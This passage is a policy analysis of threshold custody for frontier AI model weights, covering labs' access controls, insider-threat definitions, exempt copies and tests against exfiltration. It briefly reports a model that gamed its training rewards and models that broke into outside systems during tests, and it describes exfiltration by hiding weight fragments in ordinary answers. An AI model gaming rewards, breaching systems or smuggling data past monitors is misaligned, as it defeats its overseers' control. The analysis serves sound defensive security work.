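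## How much friction labs have accepted

Threshold custody takes time from keyholders, engineers and researchers. Labs already use weaker controls on weight access, and their publications give some idea of how much lost time they will tolerate. They have accepted some delays, used software to shorten others, and declined some protections. Anthropic appears to have published the most detail, so much of the evidence is self-reported by one company.

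### Anthropic's two-party control

In May 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. The company designed them for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The protections include a two-party rule for weights. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee who needs access goes through these steps:

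1. The employee logs in with a physical security key.
2. The employee gives a reason for the request.
3. A second person approves the request when it comes in.
4. The permission expires automatically after a limited period.

Waiting for a second person probably takes the most time. A colleague has to be available when someone asks for access, so nobody can save up a week's requests for one meeting, as keyholders can with leases. Because access expires automatically, someone who works on the weights for months has to keep asking. In October 2024, Anthropic also planned to give researchers convenient tools that don't need direct access to the weights, which would reduce the number of people asking.

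Anthropic has accepted the friction of a second approver and still launched 16 models between February and November 2026, so the requirement is compatible with a fast release schedule. This is only weak evidence that a quorum would be too, because the second approver can presumably be a colleague in the same office, while a 3-of-5 quorum needs three of only five keyholders, some of whom may be asleep.

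### Reviews that software speeds up

Anthropic also tightened the rules for changing code in the repositories that hold model weights and security infrastructure. Some changes need extra reviewers, engineers must sign their changes cryptographically, and named teams own the most important files. To protect productivity, the company uses Claude to help review routine changes, mainly those to less sensitive files and small edits made after a colleague has approved a change. Anthropic reports that the new rules don't significantly slow its engineers, but gives no figures.

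The company therefore kept the check and used automation to remove much of the waiting. It is hard to tell how much this weakens security. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives an example from a related job, checking the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning. By spring 2026, problems in these tasks were appearing faster than staff could filter or fix them. In some cases, staff dismissed warnings from automated monitors as false alarms, and flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. In those cases, the monitors were more reliable than the staff. But if Claude reviews code that Claude wrote, it may miss its own mistakes.

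Anthropic expected ASL-3 security to require 5 to 10% of its employees, and 5.2% worked on security when it activated the standard. A year earlier, the company had put the share at about 8%, possibly using a broader definition.

Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps, so some people or systems were working outside those controls, as probably happens at any large company. Anthropic did not publish how many.

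The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* recounts a later security gap, disclosed in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. A few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an access key and used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. Nobody took any weights. A quorum on the weights wouldn't have helped, because the contractors only had to send prompts to a model that was already running.

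### Insiders outside the standard

Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before launching Opus 4. The standard requires the company to be "highly protected" against most attackers who try to steal weights. According to Anthropic, the only insiders the standard had explicitly excluded until then were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in the version that took effect on 14 May, also excludes "sophisticated insiders", who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or the ability to request temporary access. The standard still covers "basic insiders", who have neither.

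The standard therefore doesn't cover anyone who can request weights through the two-party control. The control still applies to them, but Anthropic doesn't claim to be highly protected against them. It described the revision as minor.

The day after the launch, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, accused Anthropic of quietly weakening its standard at the last minute so that it could meet it. Outsiders don't know how many employees have this kind of access, but Greenblatt thought it could be a large share of the technical staff. Hackers often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a lab that can't withstand its own engineers may not withstand organized criminals either, which the standard does cover. Greenblatt also suspected that Anthropic had been failing the old standard, but listed ways it could have complied.

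According to Greenblatt, Anthropic justified the change by arguing that model theft contributes little to the danger from amateur weapon-makers, and that the risks from a model able to do an entry-level researcher's job don't depend on theft. Greenblatt had some sympathy with the argument about weapons but found the one about research weaker, because a careless or hostile group could use a stolen model to speed up its own AI development.

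Anthropic didn't give friction as its reason, so it is an inference that the company was refusing it. The inference is reasonable because protecting weights from the people who work with them slows research more than any other part of security. One reply in the discussion of Greenblatt's post gave the example of having a randomly chosen colleague inspect all the code and commands whenever a researcher does something unusual with the weights. Anthropic did say it would keep improving its protection against more sophisticated insiders, so it may be fairer to say that it postponed the friction than that it refused it.

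### Whether cloud executives are insiders

In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, raised a related problem with cloud companies. The argument of Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, has four steps:

1. ASL-3 promises protection against corporate espionage teams.
2. Anthropic runs Claude in many data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
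3. A senior executive at one of these companies could give such a team physical access to the machines.
4. A competent team could then extract the weights without too much difficulty, because ordinary data centres lack most of the protections that Anthropic itself has recommended.

Habryka concluded that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy, but did not consider the arrangement especially reckless. Habryka estimated a chance of about 6% that, within a year, any of the three companies would think an attempt worth the risk.

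Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applies ASL-3 protections everywhere it deploys its models and had made no exceptions for cloud companies. Clinton could not discuss particular partners. According to Habryka, Clinton said in a later message that the May revision addressed the concern.

Holden Karnofsky, also at Anthropic, argued that the scenario was out of scope because the people involved counted as sophisticated insiders. He doubted that these companies have teams for stealing from partners, or that executives would approve such a theft until AI is far more capable. The main concern at ASL-3 was individuals and small terrorist groups, and he thought keeping out most opportunistic attackers was enough to deal with them.

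Habryka reported that roughly 5 to 15 people, when asked, did not read "insider" this way. Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's definition covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, while readers of the policy would expect 50 to 100. Karnofsky answered that thousands of people at partner companies did not have authorized access to the weights. Karnofsky also admitted not knowing why the definition refers to access to *systems* that process weights, and offered to push for clearer wording.

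Another participant pointed out that Amazon designs its servers so that none of its staff, however senior, can read customers' data, and that an outside security firm had found no gaps in the design. Habryka replied that people with unlimited physical access to hardware have a long history of breaking into it. The attacks published in 2025 and 2026 on confidential-computing chips support Habryka's point.

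Habryka has the better case on the wording, because the policy defines insiders in a footnote to the words "internal employees" and covers other companies' data centres under a separate requirement. Karnofsky's view of the risk is plausible, since a cloud company caught stealing a customer's model would face prosecution and could lose many other customers. A lab that adopts threshold custody can avoid this argument by stating which outside organizations' staff the scheme has to restrain.

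### Anthropic's policy since February 2026

In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised to delete a model's weights if it couldn't secure the model to the required standard, even with interim measures. It also promised to pause training of any model that was at least as capable until the security was ready. These steps would have caused far more friction than any approval rule.

Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company now lists what it plans to do itself separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table shows part of both lists for models that can automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it.

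| Subject | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers | Security roughly at RAND's SL4 |
| Insiders | Central logs of all critical AI development, with AI searching them for worrying behavior | Controls or monitoring strong enough to restrain everyone up to the chief executive |
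| Commitment | Public goals, on which the company reports its progress | None unless it is confident that rivals are doing the same |

The recommendation on insiders has a purpose close to that of threshold custody. It mainly concerns people who get around the rules on using a model, but it also covers those who modify one without permission. Anthropic's own plan relies on monitoring insiders. Logging doesn't slow anyone down. It can deter people or help catch them afterwards, but it can't stop an executive who is willing to be caught.

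In an amended securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic said it had met this capability threshold, based on the progress it expects from future models. The recommendation therefore now applies to Anthropic itself.

Anthropic does promise to delay development if it has, or will soon have, such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It calls its security goals ambitious but achievable, and admits that they can conflict with immediate commercial priorities. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, notes that the company describes these goals as "no hard commitments".

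### Work that stopped for security

Anthropic has accepted some substantial interruptions to its work even without firm commitments. In April 2026 its security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen defences, which took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their previous work.

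The effort cut how many people and programs have standing access to systems containing weights or customer data. It also set the company's computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, which goes further than the preliminary egress caps of 2025.

The company also accepted delays in training. In February 2026 it discarded three days of reinforcement learning after the model learned to game its rewards. In April it stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month while it rebuilt the software behind them. After models broke into outside systems during tests, it paused higher-risk training tasks for several weeks. These delays were for the quality and safety of training and had little to do with theft, but they show that a leading lab will accept weeks of delay when it thinks a problem is urgent.

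Labs have found isolated networks harder to accept. In February 2026 Anthropic proposed a small "mock secure research environment", a model of its main research systems under extreme security, partly to learn how much that security would reduce productivity. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records that in May it moved the deadline for the first phase from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could concentrate on more ordinary improvements. Anthropic was also sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years.

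By October the company had built the prototype and run work in it, mostly without matching physical security. In its roadmap, Anthropic (2026) says it plans to move some systems that run models into isolated environments in the near future. The May estimate may have been too pessimistic, or the company may have chosen the easiest part, since a system that runs a finished model changes much less often than a research cluster. The roadmap gives no figure for lost productivity.

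### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI described a similar approval rule in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024). Several people must approve before anyone gets access to the storage that holds its sensitive research weights.

Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) included a security level at which nobody outside the core research team could access raw weights alone, with exceptions for business needs. Much like Anthropic's insider definition, that rule adds friction for people who seldom need the weights but not for those who use them daily. In 2025 Google DeepMind began using RAND's scale, recommending SL3 for models that substantially accelerate AI development and SL4 for models that could replace any of Google's AI research teams.

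Both companies also tie their precautions to what rivals do. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, and promises to say so publicly. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that whether it adopted its own measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Either company may have changed its rules since. With Anthropic's revision in February 2026, all three labs have published policies under which they might not take on the full burden of security alone.

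### Switching on SL5 in six months

Thiergart and colleagues designed the draft SL5 standard with this competitive pressure in mind. They want a lab to be able to move to SL5 within six months of deciding to, so that it can keep its ordinary working methods for now and change them only when the threat justifies it.

A lab can introduce approval rules and a ban on interactive coding fairly late, but it has to put up buildings, replace network equipment and vet hundreds of people in advance, because that work can't be done in a few weeks. Anthropic's mock environment suggests how slow the work is. It took six months, from April to September 2026, to produce a small prototype and a list of the controls needed, although staff spent part of that time on other security work.

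Six months is also a long time given how fast AI is developing. Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. A lab that wanted SL5 in place by then would have had to commit to it by the summer of 2026. Anthropic's deadline for broad security improvements less demanding than SL5 is 1 July 2027.

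### What 20 minutes a day costs

If the example lab has 1,000 researchers and security rules make each one wait 20 minutes a day, each loses about 4% of an eight-hour day. Across the lab, that is equivalent to losing about 42 full-time researchers.

The working time lost could be lower, because people can do something else while they wait, or higher, if the interruption makes them lose their train of thought. The table compares the wait with other demands on staff time, counting a working year as 230 eight-hour days. Anthropic didn't say how long each team was away from its usual work, so the ten-week figure is a guess.

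| Cost | Person-years per year |
|---|---|
| 1,000 researchers wait 20 minutes a day | 42 |
| Only the 100 who need direct access wait | 4 |
| Anthropic's 150 engineers, reassigned for ten weeks | 33 |
| Keyholders' own work on leases and launches | 0.1 |

Keyholders lose little time compared with the researchers who wait for them, so a lab can reduce friction mainly by cutting how many researchers wait and how often. If most staff can use prompts and approved job templates, the time lost falls by about nine-tenths.

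Labs care more about speed than headcount. If progress slowed in proportion to researchers' lost time, a 4% loss would delay a year's work by about 15 days. The real delay is probably shorter, because progress also depends on computation, which continues while people wait. Anthropic likewise notes in its definition of faster progress that doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double the output.

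But each day of delay loses more progress as research accelerates. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic reported in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. At double speed, a 15-day delay would lose a month of progress at the old rate. A lab that believes it is in a close race might refuse such a delay, even though Anthropic has accepted interruptions of similar length for other reasons.

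Approval delays also slow AI agents, which can work around the clock. An agent that needs ten approvals a day and waits 20 minutes for each loses 200 minutes, or 14% of its time. This gives labs a strong reason to let software approve agents' requests. Threshold custody can allow that for work inside an approved lease or training window, but not for opening the vault.

### Evidence that is missing

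No lab appears to have published how long its staff wait for access to weights, how many requests they make, or how many requests approvers refuse. Without the number of refusals, outsiders can't tell whether approvers read the requests. The number of people who can ask for access is also not public, so Greenblatt and Habryka had to guess it.

The most useful missing figure is probably the productivity loss that Anthropic set out to test in its mock environment. Labs have reasons to withhold such figures, which could help attackers and embarrass the company. But a rough percentage would reveal little about the defences and could help other labs plan.

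Anthropic's current policy could reveal some of this. It requires a risk report every three to six months that covers any noteworthy departures from the protections the company had described. These could include exceptions to two-party control, although the company decides what is noteworthy and can redact details.

No frontier lab is known to use a threshold scheme for its weights, so there is also no record of researchers working under one. A lab could collect this evidence in a small trial, by putting a few teams under the stricter rules for a month and comparing their waiting times, finished experiments and requests for exemptions with those of similar teams.

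## Deciding which copies to exempt

If the example lab's keyholders had to approve every opening of every copy, live copies alone would take 600 person-hours a day. Some copies, called *working copies*, therefore have to open without a fresh quorum. *Vault copies* are stored and open only when a quorum acts. Every team can find a reason to make its own copy a working copy, so the lab needs a procedure for deciding which copies to exempt.

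### Drawing the line

The lab can put each kind of copy through four questions, in this order:

1. Could a thief use it without any other protected file, and is it capable enough to be worth protecting? If not, ordinary encryption will do.
2. Can the people or software that use it wait for a quorum? If so, it belongs in the vault.
3. If they can't wait, will it open only on machines that prove what code they are running, behind a limit on outgoing data? If not, it stays in the vault until the lab has built such a place for the work.
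4. Does the file already exist? If so, the keyholders approve a lease for it. If not, as with the next checkpoint of a training run, they approve the job that will write it, and that job's machines open it automatically.

Under the third question, inconvenience alone never justifies an exemption. A researcher who wants a merged variant on a workstation may have a good reason not to wait, but a workstation can't keep the weights contained, so the lab has to move the work into an enclave.

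The second question needs a numerical limit, or every team will say it can't wait. Suppose a request to open a vault copy takes three keyholders ten minutes each, and the lab is willing to spend ten person-hours a week on such requests. That allows 20 openings a week. If staff opened each of the example lab's 100 merged variants once a month, they would make about 23 requests a week, which exceeds the limit. A variant that a team uses every day should therefore run under a lease, while the stored file stays in the vault.

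The table puts each kind of copy into one of four classes.

| Copy | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training state kept from each day | Quorum for each opening | Staff seldom need it and can wait an hour |
| Training state from the last 24 hours | Automatic inside an enclave | A crashed run can't wait, and only the job that wrote it can open it |
| Current reinforcement-learning snapshots and updates | Automatic inside an enclave | The job makes a new one every 5 minutes |
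| Reinforcement-learning snapshot kept from each day | Quorum for each opening | Few people need it after training moves on |
| Release candidate | Quorum for each lease | Testers open it many times in a few weeks, on machines the lab can name |
| Master copy of a released model | Quorum for each opening | Staff open it only to prepare files for the sites |
| Compressed version for customers | Quorum for each lease | It has nearly full capability, and servers load it constantly |
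| Encrypted file or cache at a site | Quorum for each lease | Servers read it at every restart |
| Live copy | Quorum for each lease | There are too many to approve singly |
| Merged variant in storage | Quorum for each opening | It contains the whole parent model |
| Version without safety training | Quorum for each opening | Staff seldom need it, and an insider can misuse it through a chat window |
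| Retired model | Quorum for each opening | No customer is waiting for it |
| Backup of any complete model | Quorum for each opening | Restoring one is rare, and an easier route would bypass the vault |
| Adapter in an approved format | No custody | It does nothing without its base |
| Distilled model above the lab's capability thresholds | Quorum for each opening | It can do what the lab is trying to protect |
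| Distilled model below them | No custody | A thief gains little |

A copy can change class. For example, a release candidate moves to the vault when testing ends. The serious mistakes happen when a team moves a file to a looser class for a week and forgets to move it back.

### Coverage at the example lab

Suppose the example lab is near the end of a 90-day training run while it serves its three current models to customers.

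| Copies | Number | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Kept training states | 90 | 2,160 TB |
| Merged variants | 100 | 200 TB |
| Master copies of released models | 3 | 6 TB |
| **All vault copies** | **193** | **2,366 TB** |
| Live copies | 6,000 | 12,000 TB |
| Training states from the last 24 hours | 48 | 1,152 TB |
| **All working copies** | **6,048** | **13,152 TB** |

The vault holds 193 of 6,241 copies, or 3.1%, but 15% of the total by size because training states are so large. If the lab also kept one reinforcement-learning snapshot a day for 30 days, the vault would hold 223 copies, or 3.6% of the total number.

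A lab could just as truthfully report 100%, since a quorum approved the 30 leases for the live copies and the working window for the recent checkpoints. It should publish both numbers and label each.

Coverage is more informative when measured separately for each model. The example lab's main model has one master copy in the vault and 2,000 live copies, so the vault does almost nothing to stop someone stealing it from a running server. But a finished model awaiting release, a retired model, or a version without safety training may have no live copies. The lab can keep every copy of such a model in the vault, so that a thief can get it only through the quorum. An unreleased model may also be the lab's most valuable asset.

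### Whether one exempt copy defeats the scheme

A thief needs only one complete copy, and the example lab leaves 6,048 copies open. Suppose each copy has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being stolen each year, independently of the others. The chance of losing at least one of the lab's 6,241 copies in a year is then 6.1%. Perfect protection for all 193 vault copies would lower that to 5.9%, which hardly justifies five keyholders' time.

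The arithmetic is right, but the equal odds are an assumption that the lab can change. A live copy that nobody can take out of the building, or run on any machine outside it, is no use to a thief. What matters is therefore how many exempt copies are *removable*, and the lab should aim for none. A copy is removable if someone could do any of the following:

- send the readable weights out before the security team would notice;
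- get the data key out and also reach the encrypted file from outside;
- carry off a drive or server and open it somewhere else.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) reach a similar position in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, though they start by asking how one country could check what another does with its AI models. To monitor every running copy of a model, they suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre and then watching that data centre closely.

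They also describe a hardware limit that would help. Each group of 128 chips would have fast connections within the group but a very slow link to everything else, fast enough to send out a model's answers but too slow to join a larger training run. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. At the example lab, such a group would hold two live copies, which together send out about 20 KB of text per second. At that speed, copying out a 2 TB model would take just over three years. A thief who controlled all 300 groups at a site could take a different piece of the model from each and finish in under four days, so the limit protects much better against someone who has broken into a few machines than against someone who controls the whole site.

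An old checkpoint in ordinary storage is removable if the administrator of the key service can release its key. Vault custody fixes that for the 193 stored copies, but the other 6,048 need containment, so a lab that builds only the vault addresses 3% of the copies. Containment should come first for a model already in wide use, but if the lab hasn't released the model yet, the vault is the quicker gain.

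No lab can honestly promise that the number is zero against every attacker. Scher and Thiergart doubted in 2024 that existing AI chips were secure enough against well-resourced states, and later physical attacks on confidential-computing hardware support that doubt. A lab that claims zero therefore has to say which attackers it means. ASIS International, an association for security professionals, notes that the EU's Code of Practice already requires companies to specify which threat actors their security measures address.

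### Misuse of a copy where it stands

An insider may not need to remove a model's weights to misuse it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) study internal deployment, the use of an AI system only inside the company that built it. Staff may have access to a more capable system than anyone outside, possibly with fewer safeguards. One of their two main worries is that a company could use internal deployment to accumulate, unnoticed, enough power to disrupt democratic institutions. They wrote that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent at the time.

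Anthropic has already limited access to one model, Claude Mythos, to its staff and a few customers, as *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* describes. Mythos can find and exploit software flaws on its own, so there was a good safety reason to keep it from the public, but the restriction also gave insiders an advantage.

A threshold on opening the weights does very little here because it doesn't limit their use afterward. If three keyholders sign a 30-day lease for 200 live copies, each producing 2,500 tokens per second, those copies can generate 1.3 trillion tokens before anyone needs the keyholders' approval again.

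The lease can limit some kinds of misuse because it names the approved serving software, and the lab can build filters and usage logs into that software. An executive who wanted to switch them off would need a new approval for different software. Stix and colleagues recommend tiered access based on what each person's work requires, and two oversight bodies, a board and a team, to supervise internal use. The logs would be more useful if at least one person who reads them didn't report to the executives whose prompts they contain.

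Another check is to account for the chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a data centre keep a register of what its chips do, let outsiders verify samples by rerunning the work, and show that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden training run. The accounting would have to be very precise to rule out misuse at the example lab. One per cent of its 384,000 chips is 3,840, roughly the number Mistral used to train Large 4 in two months. The limit on links between groups of chips would stop the 3,840 from training a model together, but they could still run 60 live copies and produce 13 billion tokens a day.

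The remaining risk is an authorized user whose requests look ordinary. An executive could ask for help in outmanoeuvring a regulator or the company's own board, and the logged requests would look much like normal strategy work. Keyholders can't approve prompts one by one, for the same reason they can't approve restarts. Forethought proposes sharing frontier systems with multiple stakeholders, so that no small group has capabilities that everyone else lacks, and auditing for secret loyalties. Neither remedy depends on who holds the keys, and sharing access conflicts with the aim of keeping few copies in few places.

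### Why the cryptocurrency split doesn't carry over

Companies that hold cryptocurrency for customers also divide their holdings, keeping most offline, where the keys never touch a connected computer, and a little online for daily withdrawals. In May 2026 Hong Kong's regulators told banks and similar institutions to keep at least 98% of client holdings offline and to split the keys, according to Fintech News Hong Kong's *Hong Kong's New Virtual Asset Rules* (2026). Hong Kong's guidelines for trading platforms also require a compensation arrangement that covers all online client holdings and half of those offline.

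This works because each coin is separate. A thief who empties the online store gets 2% of the money, and the other 98% is as safe as before. But every copy of a model's weights is complete. If the example lab somehow put 98% of its 6,241 copies in the vault, about 125 would still be outside it, and stealing any one of them would give a thief the whole model. Cutting the number of exempt copies from 6,048 to 125 reduces the opportunities for theft, but not the loss if a theft succeeds.

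Stolen money can also be replaced, whereas a lab cannot make leaked weights secret again. IBTimes UK's *Binance Sees $4.65B Withdrawal Spike After Hack* (2026) reports that after the $6.3 billion theft from Binance, the exchange replenished the affected assets and restored its services, although customers withdrew a net $4.72 billion.

Offline storage has its own weaknesses. *New SFC Custody Requirements for VATPs*, a newsletter from the law firm Charltons, explains that Hong Kong regulators tightened their custody rules after thefts from overseas virtual asset trading platforms exposed weaknesses in both online and offline systems, including in day-to-day management and oversight of outside suppliers. Offline storage of model weights depends on suppliers and daily management in much the same way.

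A lab can come closest to the cryptocurrency split by dividing its holdings by model. If it serves a weaker model to customers and keeps its strongest one in the vault, a thief who breaks into the serving sites gets only the weaker model. The potential loss therefore depends on the most capable model the lab exempts. Keeping the strongest model in the vault is expensive, because customers pay most for the best model and researchers want to use it too. As a compromise, a lab could run its strongest model in one well-guarded enclave and weaker ones at the other nine sites, so that a thief seeking the strongest model would have one place to attack instead of ten.

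### Rules for exemptions

The example lab needs only 31 exemptions for its 6,048 working copies, made up of 30 leases and one training window. Keyholders can read a list that short in one sitting, provided it stays short. Each entry should have:

- **A named owner.** One person, not a team, answers for the exemption. If that person leaves, it ends in two weeks unless a successor signs for it.
- **An expiry date.** Ninety days is a reasonable maximum, since it covers the example lab's longest training run. At expiry the key service stops releasing keys without anybody having to remember.
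- **A count.** The entry gives the largest number of copies it allows, and the key service refuses the next one.
- **The containment it relies on.** The entry names the enclave or site and its limit on outgoing data, so that a change to either one reopens the decision.

The lab also needs a limit on the total number of live copies. Thirty leases of up to 250 copies each would allow 7,500, but the lab runs 6,000. A limit of 6,600 leaves room to shift work between sites during an outage, and it would reveal slow growth that isn't visible in any single lease.

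A lab should publish its total number of exemptions. Anthropic has said that it is working to reduce exceptions to its controls, but outsiders can't tell whether it is succeeding without a number. Every three months, a lab could publish how many vault copies, working copies and exemptions it has, how many exemptions ended on time, and how many copies it believes are removable. A thief would learn little from these figures if they left out locations. Competitors would learn something about the lab's computing capacity, so a lab might round the count of live copies and give the exact count to an auditor.

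### Testing the scheme

A register shows what the lab believes about its copies, and the following tests can prove it wrong.

**Sampling storage.** Ordinary storage outside the enclaves should contain no readable weights, and an auditor can check this by reading random blocks. Suppose the example lab has 20 PB of such storage. A forgotten 2 TB copy would fill one ten-thousandth of the space, so reading 30,000 random blocks of 1 MB gives a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. That is only 30 GB, which is little enough to read every week. Encrypted data looks like random noise, while most weights don't because their values cluster around zero. Heavily compressed weights are harder to tell apart from noise. Sampling is good at finding copies left behind through carelessness, but it will miss a copy that an insider has privately encrypted.

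Once a month, the lab runs a timed recovery drill in which a quorum opens a randomly chosen vault copy on an isolated machine. Staff then check that the model runs and encrypt it again under a new data key. If one vault copy in ten can no longer be opened, twelve drills have a 72% chance of finding at least one. Some drills should happen at night, and some with two of the five keyholders told not to answer.

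The SL5 draft includes regular tests of whether anyone can get data out, and Thiergart and colleagues leave the frequency to each lab. The test team should try to steal a decoy, a 2 TB file of made-up weights registered and encrypted like a real model. The team can start with a site administrator's access one month and a researcher's the next. It should also try slow methods that the draft tells labs to watch for, such as hiding pieces of the decoy in ordinary-looking answers. The team should record how much data left before anyone noticed. If outgoing data is limited to 1 MB per second and the alarm comes after two days, up to 173 GB will have left, or about 9% of the decoy.

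**Emergency openings.** The lab should calculate what share of openings used break-glass (emergency) access, counting only openings that would normally need a quorum. If staff used break-glass access three times in a week with 30 normal lease renewals, the share is 9%. Including 6,000 automatic reloads a day would lower it to less than 0.01%.

No lab has published results like these, so the limits in the next table are judgements that a lab should adjust after its first year.

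| Measure | The scheme is working | It has become a formality |
|---|---|---|
| Readable weights in the storage sample | None, or one stray copy that staff trace within a day | They turn up in sample after sample |
| Recovery drill | A quorum opens a working model within a few hours | The copy won't open, or it opens within minutes at any hour |
| Attempted removal | An alarm before a tenth of the decoy has left | The team finishes, or nobody notices until the team reports it |
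| Emergency share of openings | Under 2% | Over 10%, or the same site every week |
| Requests that keyholders question or refuse | A few each quarter | None in a year |
| Exemptions | Some end at each review | The keyholders renew every one unchanged |

Consistently fast night drills can be a sign that the key is not properly split. If a quorum forms within 15 minutes on only 16% of nights, as estimated earlier, five night drills in a row would all be that fast by luck only about once in 10,000 tries. Unless the keyholders are on call, somebody probably holds several shares or a spare copy of the whole key.

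Approval records can look perfect even when a scheme has stopped working. On the day of the Bybit theft, a count of signatures would have shown full compliance. Questions and refusals are better evidence that approvers are reading the requests, and occasionally planting a faulty request to see whether they catch it is better still.

When the readings are bad, adding keyholders or another approval step will usually make them worse, because people skim requests when there are too many. The lab should first reduce the number of requests by deleting stored models that nobody needs and moving variants in daily use to leases. If the example lab deleted 80 of its 100 merged variants, the vault would hold 113 copies and coverage by count would fall from 3.1% to 1.8%, but the lab would be safer because there would be 80 fewer models to steal. The test results should go to all five keyholders and at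 least one person outside the company. Otherwise, an executive whom the scheme is meant to restrain could be the only person who knows it has stopped working.
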